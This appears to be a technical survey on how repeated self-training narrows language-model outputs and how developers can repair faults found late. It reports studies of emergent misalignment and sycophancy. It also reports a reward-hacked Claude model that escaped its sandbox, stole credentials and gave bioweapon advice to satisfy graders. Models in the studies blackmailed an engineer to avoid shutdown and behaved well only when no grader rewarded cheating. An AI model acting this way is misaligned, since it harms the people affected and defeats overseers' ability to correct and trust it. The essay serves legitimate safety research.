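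*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds of self-training. The theorem explains how self-training becomes stable, but it gives no reason to expect the stable answer to be safe, because "poor" here means unsure. The paper measures this by κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. The reward is the model's own log-probability for each answer. Under this reward, the ideal update raises every probability to a power above 1 and rescales, which makes the most likely answer even likelier. In the medicine example, if each kind of reply counts as one answer, κ is 1.67 for the model before narrowing and 1.03 for the one stuck on the mildly bad reply, so the stuck model counts as the better starting point.

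### Llama 2 and samples from earlier rounds

Meta trained successive versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, by rejection sampling. Up to the third version, it used only samples from the version immediately before. The models kept improving overall, but this repeated selection made some abilities worse. For example, the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines of poetry.

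From then on, they added the best samples from all earlier rounds. They report that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but give no figures. The episode is now mainly of historical interest, and it concerned forgotten abilities rather than a failed safety correction. Still, a production team found that samples from the latest model alone were too narrow a source.

Older samples also carry older standards. An answer that scored well in the first round may contain exactly the fault that the third round was meant to remove, so a developer should score the whole pool again with the current reward model. This removes only the faults that the reward model recognises. (Averaging the model's weights with the base model's also brings back earlier variation, but it weakens safety training directly.)

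### Other ways to keep variation

A penalty for moving away from a reference model slows narrowing, but its effect over several rounds depends on which model is the reference. If the reference is always the original model, the limit on total change stays the same regardless of the number of rounds. If each round instead uses the previous round's result as its reference, the limits multiply, so the total change allowed grows with each round. With an unchanged reward, four such rounds would ideally produce the same model as one round with a penalty a quarter as strong.

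An ordinary penalty also holds back improvement. When Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics, a strong penalty severely limited the gain in reward. They consistently got higher accuracy with a penalty that applies only to correct answers than with the ordinary one, at a similar level of variety among correct answers. To calculate it, they take the change in each correct answer's log-probability relative to the reference, subtract the average change over all the correct answers in the group, and penalise what is left. If every correct answer becomes three times as likely, for example, the penalty is zero.

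The ordinary penalty discourages removing the reference model's faults as much as it discourages losing its useful variety. A version designed for safety could protect variety among safe answers, the kind that made refusals last longer in the HEx-PHI experiment, without tying the model to its old unsafe answers. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, restrict the penalty in another way. They found that a safety-trained Qwen model gives higher probability than its base model to tokens such as "I", "cannot" and "but" when it answers harmful requests. Raising the logits of 50 such tokens cut the share of successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of random tokens had almost no effect. During later fine-tuning, their method, PACT, keeps the probabilities of only these tokens close to the safety-trained model's. With up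 to 10% harmful examples in the new data, attacks succeeded in 6 to 9% of cases on one benchmark and 14 to 30% on another, and accuracy on the new tasks stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty on all tokens was either too weak to preserve safety or too strong to let the model learn.

PACT lets most of the vocabulary change but keeps the words used in refusals fixed. A developer who later finds that the model refuses too much would have to remove PACT's penalty before correcting this. Attack-based tests would not reveal excessive refusals because they contain no harmless requests.

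Annotated training starts much earlier, in pretraining, where Springer and colleagues put short tags for topic, place or characters before each passage of text. During SFT they trained on the responses but excluded the tags from the loss, so SFT did not directly teach the model which tags to choose. When it answers, the model writes its own tags and then a response to match. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between ordinary SFT and the base model. Average scores on standard tests were 62.3 with the method and 62.4 without it.

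The method needs annotated pretraining, so a developer cannot add it to a finished model. Using tags only in SFT gave the one-billion-parameter model a diversity of 7.06, between 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. In a separate test with less varied SFT data, the method lost much less diversity than ordinary SFT, which suggests that it could also preserve diversity over several rounds. The main experiments did not test safety. If the tags covered intentions as well as topics, the method might preserve harmful intentions along with harmless variety, so a developer would have to tag only things that can safely vary.

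Selecting training examples by gradient protects safety between rounds, though it does little for variety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* applies this method to ordinary task data, such as questions and summaries. It computes each example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the model's weights, and keeps the fifth of the examples closest to the median. Attacks on a Qwen model succeeded in 2.1% of cases before fine-tuning and 5.8% after fine-tuning on these examples, compared with 12.7% after fine-tuning on a random fifth and 18.4% on the fifth with the largest gradients. Using the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

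The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, unlike the model's usual wordy ones. Safety corrections also have to differ from what the model usually writes. SFT gradients are largest for replies to which the model assigns low probability, so filtering out safety examples with large gradients could discard exactly those that teach the missing behaviour. The filter is much better suited to the harmless data used between corrections than to the corrections themselves.

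### What more variety costs

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a conflict between safety, which calls for answers that converge, and creative uses, which reward answers that differ. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) sampled 64 answers to each harmful request from a Qwen model. Raising the temperature or sampling from more of the unlikely tokens steadily increased the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer.

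That measure suits an attacker who can try 64 times, but it is a poor guide to the average answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. The models fully complied least often at the highest temperature, in 3.0% of cases, although Larsen warns that some answers at that temperature may have been incoherent. More varied sampling therefore makes a rare failure easier to find without necessarily making failures more common.

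Developers can sample widely during training and testing, then serve users at a low temperature. Hajra and colleagues built a sampler that starts many short partial answers, drops those that are similar or unpromising, and completes the rest. When they used the resulting unsafe answers as negative examples in safety training, 24% of later attacks succeeded, compared with 36% when the negative examples came from ordinary sampling, where repeated refusals added little to the training signal. A low temperature protects users only if the developer controls the software that runs the model, so it does not help with open-weight models.

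### What to measure before each round

Before a round of RL or rejection sampling, a team needs to know how often a model's answers to the same prompt differ in safety score. Total entropy is a poor substitute, partly because it also falls when the model makes fewer mistakes. In the mathematics experiments by Huang and colleagues, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones.

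Larsen's results suggest what direct measurement would show. Across all 20 settings, 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, received answers with different safety labels (refusal, partial answer or full compliance). At the highest temperature alone, the range was 13% to 24%. Nearly nine in ten requests about copyrighted material received answers with different labels, but none of the 15 about self-harm did. Another round of RL would therefore have plenty of variation to select from on copyright but almost none on self-harm.

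Larsen's stability index is the share of answers with the most common label, so it is 1 both for a model that always refuses and for one that always complies. A team should therefore record each prompt's average safety score as well as the spread of its scores. If k of n answers are safe, k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of the reward variance. Prompts with mixed answers are suitable for RL. If all the answers to a prompt are unsafe, the team needs more samples, hints or written examples. If they are all safe, there is nothing to correct on that prompt in this round.

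The number of samples needed depends on the question. Larsen found that three to ten answers usually identify a model's most common behaviour, but 64 answers still have about an even chance of missing a reply that the model gives 1% of the time. Some of the measured variation also comes from the judge that labels the answers. The labels for one Qwen model changed on 81 requests even at temperature zero, and the judge alone caused at least nine of those changes. Scoring some identical answers twice would show how much of the variation comes from the judge.

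The team should repeat the measurement after every round, at the same temperature. If the spread in a graded safety score falls by about 40% each time, the four-round calculation is a reasonable guide, and further selection will move the average by at most about two current standard deviations. If the target is farther than that, the team should add outside examples before the next round.

Scoring answers for the mistake the correction is most likely to cause also helps. A team that selects for caution should also sample answers to harmless questions and check how many are still helpful. In the four-round example, this test would have been most useful after the first round, when selection could still have undone the whole change.

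## Repairing misbehaviour discovered late

If testing misses a fault, later training may select for it. For example, an assistant whose reward favours agreeable answers could come to flatter its users in nearly every reply before anyone objects. By then, training has narrowed the model's outputs around the fault, so good replies are rare and the most likely alternatives may be similar faults.

### Where the freed probability goes

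The most direct repair is to penalise the bad reply. Suppose a narrowed model gives a bad reply with probability 0.98, a similar bad reply with 0.019 and a good one with 0.001, while a broader model gives the same three with 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. If the developer lowers only the first reply's logit, the softmax redistributes the freed probability to the other two in proportion to their existing probabilities. The similar bad reply gets 95% of it (0.019/0.020) in the narrowed model, whereas the good reply gets 75% (0.30/0.40) in the broader one.

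Actual training changes the other logits too. The simplest penalty reverses SFT by raising −log π for the bad reply instead of lowering it. Each step lowers the bad reply's logit by 1 − p, where p is its probability, and raises each other reply's logit by that other reply's probability. The likelier of the two remaining replies therefore gets a larger logit increase as well as a larger share of the freed probability. In the first step, 97% of the freed probability goes to the similar bad reply in the narrowed model, and 85% goes to the good reply in the broader one. The gap widens as training continues. The table shows both models once the bad reply is down to 1%.

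| | Bad reply | Similar bad reply | Good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed model, before the penalty | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Narrowed, only the bad reply's logit lowered | 1% | 94% | 5% |
| Narrowed, reversed SFT | 1% | 98.9% | 0.08% |
| Broader model, before the penalty | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Broader, only the bad reply's logit lowered | 1% | 25% | 74% |
| Broader, reversed SFT | 1% | 4% | 95% |

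In the narrowed model, reversed SFT leaves the good reply slightly rarer than it was at the start. A developer who tracks only the bad reply would miss this, because reversed SFT looks equally successful in both models by that measure.

When training penalises one output of a softmax, most of the freed probability goes to the most likely remaining output, and outputs that were already improbable tend to become even less likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. The effect is worse in more peaked distributions, and worst when the penalised output is itself improbable.

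For example, the model stuck on the mildly bad medicine reply gives that reply 97% of the time, the wanted one 2.9% and the seriously bad one 0.1%. A developer might reasonably start by penalising the seriously bad reply. That raises the logit of the mildly bad reply by 0.97 and the logit of the wanted reply by only 0.029. The mildly bad reply therefore gains probability, 93% of it from the wanted reply and only 7% from the seriously bad one. The same penalty would not do this harm in the model that has narrowed onto the wanted reply, because there the wanted reply gains probability.

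Training on a good reply as well as against a bad one helps. In the simple three-reply model, DPO with the good reply as chosen and the bad one as rejected raises the good reply's logit and lowers the bad one's by the same amount. The probability of the similar bad reply peaks at about 23%, by which point the good reply has overtaken it. With SFT on the good reply alone, the similar bad reply rises to about 15%, after which both bad replies decline.

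Penalties have less predictable effects on replies of realistic length. The chosen and rejected texts diverge after a few words, and from that point the penalty on the rejected text acts by itself. Ren and Sutherland studied this in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference examples. During DPO, every kind of reply they tracked became less likely, including the preferred replies and paraphrases of them. The probability moved to the tokens the model already favoured most at each position. The log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, a faster rise than SFT had produced for the preferred replies. The preferred replies also lost more probability when SFT had gone on for longer before DPO. This would be expected if narrowing makes penalties misfire, although longer SFT changes more than the variety of outputs.

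One remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected replies first, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO begins to penalise them. A model trained this way was slightly worse before DPO, but after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to those of the ordinary model in 69% of comparisons and Claude did in 60%. Even the rejected replies in these datasets were reasonable, but a safety team would have to teach its model the reply it wants to remove. That is hard to recommend when the reply is rare and dangerous, and pointless when the model already shows the fault 98% of the time.

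A developer can easily predict roughly where a penalty will move the probability by drawing 1,000 replies, discarding those with the penalised fault and reading the rest. About 20 replies remain in the narrowed model, 19 of them with a similar fault, while about 400 remain in the broader model, of which 300 are good.

### How quickly a broad fault can recede

Some faults have gone away after very little training. *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that follows narrow training. For example, GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after being fine-tuned only to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the fault with 6,000 examples of insecure code and then tried to reverse it (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

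Researchers fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. It then gave misaligned answers to 44 probing questions only 0.1% of the time, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, a different domain, brought the figure down to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The step count implies 140 examples, but the paper's text gives 120 and its summary table gives 200. By any of these counts, the repair took a small fraction of the data that had caused the misalignment.

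However, the conditions were favourable. The model's misalignment score was below 20% before the repair, so it still answered most of the questions acceptably. It had narrowed to insecure code but not to malice, so it was much closer to the broader model in the three-reply example.

The mechanism behind the misalignment may also have made it easier to repair. Wang and colleagues decomposed the model's internal activity into many features and looked for those that became more active after the fine-tuning. One of them, which they call the toxic persona, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in the pretraining data. Steering the original model toward this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. If a few features like this drive many different bad answers, a few training examples may be enough to weaken all of those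 features.

The headline figures make the repair look more complete than it was. All the misbehaviours in a wider set declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on another domain had apparently limited the spread of the fault but left more of the insecure coding it came from. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning will not fix every kind of misalignment.

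Another of their experiments bears on whether narrowing a model onto good behaviour protects it from later harmful training. They used RL to reward both o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a version of it without safety training for giving bad advice or writing insecure code. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. When they instead trained GPT-4o on bad examples through SFT, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own samples, as in RL. This fits the claim that narrowing slows the damage from a bad reward but not from bad examples, although safety training does much more than reduce the variety of a model's outputs.

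### Does a repaired model stay repaired?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether such repairs last. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained in three phases, using either risky, safe and then risky answers, or safe, risky and then safe ones. During training they repeatedly sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them.

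Training on risky advice quickly misaligned the model, and about 40 safe examples were enough to realign it. More surprisingly, the repaired model stayed aligned through a second phase of risky advice, so the safe examples seemed to have protected it from being misaligned again.

The immunity depended on answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. In the abstract, they also claim that rapid realignment itself largely disappears once the lengths are matched. Their results mainly support the narrower conclusion about immunity, because the model still moved back and forth between misalignment and realignment after the lengths were matched.

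The evidence that repair can be quick is better than the evidence that it lasts, and both come from faults that researchers had introduced only shortly before. A fault reinforced by several rounds of selection may be much harder to remove. Developers who want to know whether their own repair will last should keep the format and length of the test data close to those of the repair data. Otherwise they may mistake a habit of writing long answers for resistance to bad advice. Ordinary later training can also bring the misbehaviour back, even without bad data.

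### Repairing the test case or repairing the fault

Developers usually discover a fault in a particular situation, and the obvious repair is to train on that situation. Anthropic tried this after finding that Claude 4, its leading model family in mid-2025, sometimes took extreme actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, and so did little to shape the model's behaviour when it worked as an agent with tools. They believe that the model then fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters in dramatic stories. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

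The researchers' first repair resembled rejection sampling. They generated scenarios similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and fine-tuned it on them. The average rate of misbehaviour in three test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then added an instruction to the prompt when sampling answers, for example telling the model to think carefully about its role and operate transparently, and removed it before training. In the resulting answers, the model reasoned openly about ethics instead of just avoiding the bad option. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Like the hints in mathematics, the instruction led the model to write better answers than it normally did.

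But both versions mainly repaired behaviour in the tested situations. Training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues regard direct training as risky because it removes little of the fault and makes what remains harder to detect.

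Training on data quite unlike the test scenarios generalised better. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI never has to act on its own. Three million tokens of it worked as well on the test scenarios as 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios, and gave better results in the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour in the test stayed at 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model.

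More varied safety training also helped, but the effect was smaller. The researchers added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model did not need to their RL environments for harmlessness, without changing the users' requests. Misbehaviour in the test scenarios then fell slightly but significantly faster during training. This is weaker evidence for variety itself than it seems, because the tool descriptions also make the training more like the test.

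A fault that appears only in some settings can escape ordinary testing. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, or earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. They ran large-scale RL on an Opus-class Claude model in 80 production environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. But it appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving.

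If a team repaired such a model with ordinary chat data and then tested it in ordinary chat, it would see good behaviour before and after, and could not tell whether the repair had worked. Both the repair and the test have to include settings where misbehaving brings an advantage. Hubinger, one of the researchers, concludes that standard behavioural evaluations can hardly detect a model like this, and expects that auditors will need other techniques, such as examining the model's internal activity. In an encouraging result of that kind, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was already more active in models trained on data with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero.

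An overall misalignment score can miss faults that remain after a repair. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different profiles. A repair could therefore halve the overall rate and leave the worst behaviour unchanged. The researchers also tracked each model's abilities, coherence and refusal rate, to avoid mistaking a damaged model for a misaligned or cautious one. When training penalises one behaviour, measuring similar behaviours separately is the obvious way to find out whether probability has shifted to them.

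### Two repairs of deployed models

OpenAI has described two repairs of models that were already in use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

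The tests before release did not include one for sycophancy. The evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company decided to release the update.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It did not first try to train the sycophancy out of the new model. The previous version had been in general use until a few days earlier, so the rollback was quick and its effects were predictable. The rollback also removed the rest of the update, including better use of memory and fresher data. It did not change the reward that had caused the trouble, and OpenAI announced separate changes to its training and release tests.

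The second case concerned a much less serious fault that lasted far longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company then found the source. It had trained the models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for this personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained two thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

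The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which RL rewards the habit, the model produces it more often, and some of those outputs then become examples for SFT. Selecting among a model's own answers can in this way turn a small preference into a fixed trait across several generations of models.

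Rolling back was no longer attractive, because the habit went back at least to GPT-5.1 and later models had improved in many other ways. OpenAI instead retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. It had also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in its search, so penalising only the word "goblin" might well have led to more trolls. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add a prompt instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to limit these mentions.

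The two cases suggest that the age of a fault affects the choice of repair. Returning to the previous version was simple four days after a release. Several months and model versions later, the fault was in the training data and in a successor already in development. Neither case shows how varied the models' answers were.

### How far back to go

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is especially useful for a narrowed model, because the checkpoint may still produce the good replies that later training made rare. Selecting in the opposite direction can undo only part of what several rounds of selection have done. Returning to a checkpoint requires finding one from before the fault that is otherwise good enough to use.

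Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for checkpoints that had learned most of the fine-tuning task without becoming misaligned. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned in both of their insecure-code training runs. Seven runs across all the models produced emergent misalignment. Five of these had a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. In the other two, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had learned 75% and 87% of the task.

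"Safe" here means that a test of 720 answers found no significant difference, so a rare fault could remain. Under adversarial prompts, the early checkpoint of one large Qwen model behaved about as badly as the fully trained version. An earlier checkpoint therefore needs the same tests as any other repaired model.

Early checkpoints help less when the fault is close to what the training teaches. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task with medical data than with code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad advice and other harmful data, and in most cases misalignment grew steadily as the model fitted the data more closely. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, and none gave a clearly better aligned model for the same fit. If a reward for pleasing users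 has made a model flatter them, going back to a less flattering checkpoint probably also gives up some of what the reward was meant to achieve.

The choice of repair for a narrowed model depends mostly on which other replies it still produces and how long it has had the fault. Penalising the faulty reply is reasonable if the next most likely replies are good, which the developer can check by reading the samples without the fault. They often are good when a model has narrowed onto good behaviour and has one remaining fault. If the model mostly gives the faulty reply and the most similar replies are also bad, a penalty alone will probably replace one fault with another.

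Retraining on written examples is suitable when good replies have become too rare to select. The examples should cover more situations than the one where the fault was found, and include harmless requests. Ren and Sutherland found that when SFT taught a model the preferred reply to one question, the model also became more likely to give that reply to other questions in the training set. Training on thousands of similar refusals could likewise make a model refuse harmless requests.

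Going back to an earlier checkpoint is best when the fault is recent and its starting point is known. In the reward-hacking study, the checkpoint from before RL never carried out an unauthorised attack in the simulations, so it would have been a much safer place to restart than the finished model. But the next run will probably produce the fault again unless the developer also changes the reward or data that caused it.

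Retraining from further back is the most expensive option, and it makes sense when the fault has spread through several generations of training data or comes from what the model learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues tried a version of this by training base models, before any chat training, on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large, carefully built set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in separate runs the benefits of this early training lasted through later RL. They had to repeat all the training that follows pretraining, but not the whole of pretraining itself.

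Retraining on this scale takes time, during which the faulty model may stay in use. An instruction in the prompt can reduce the harm in the meantime, as it did in both of OpenAI's cases, but only if narrowing has not also weakened the model's ability to follow such instructions.
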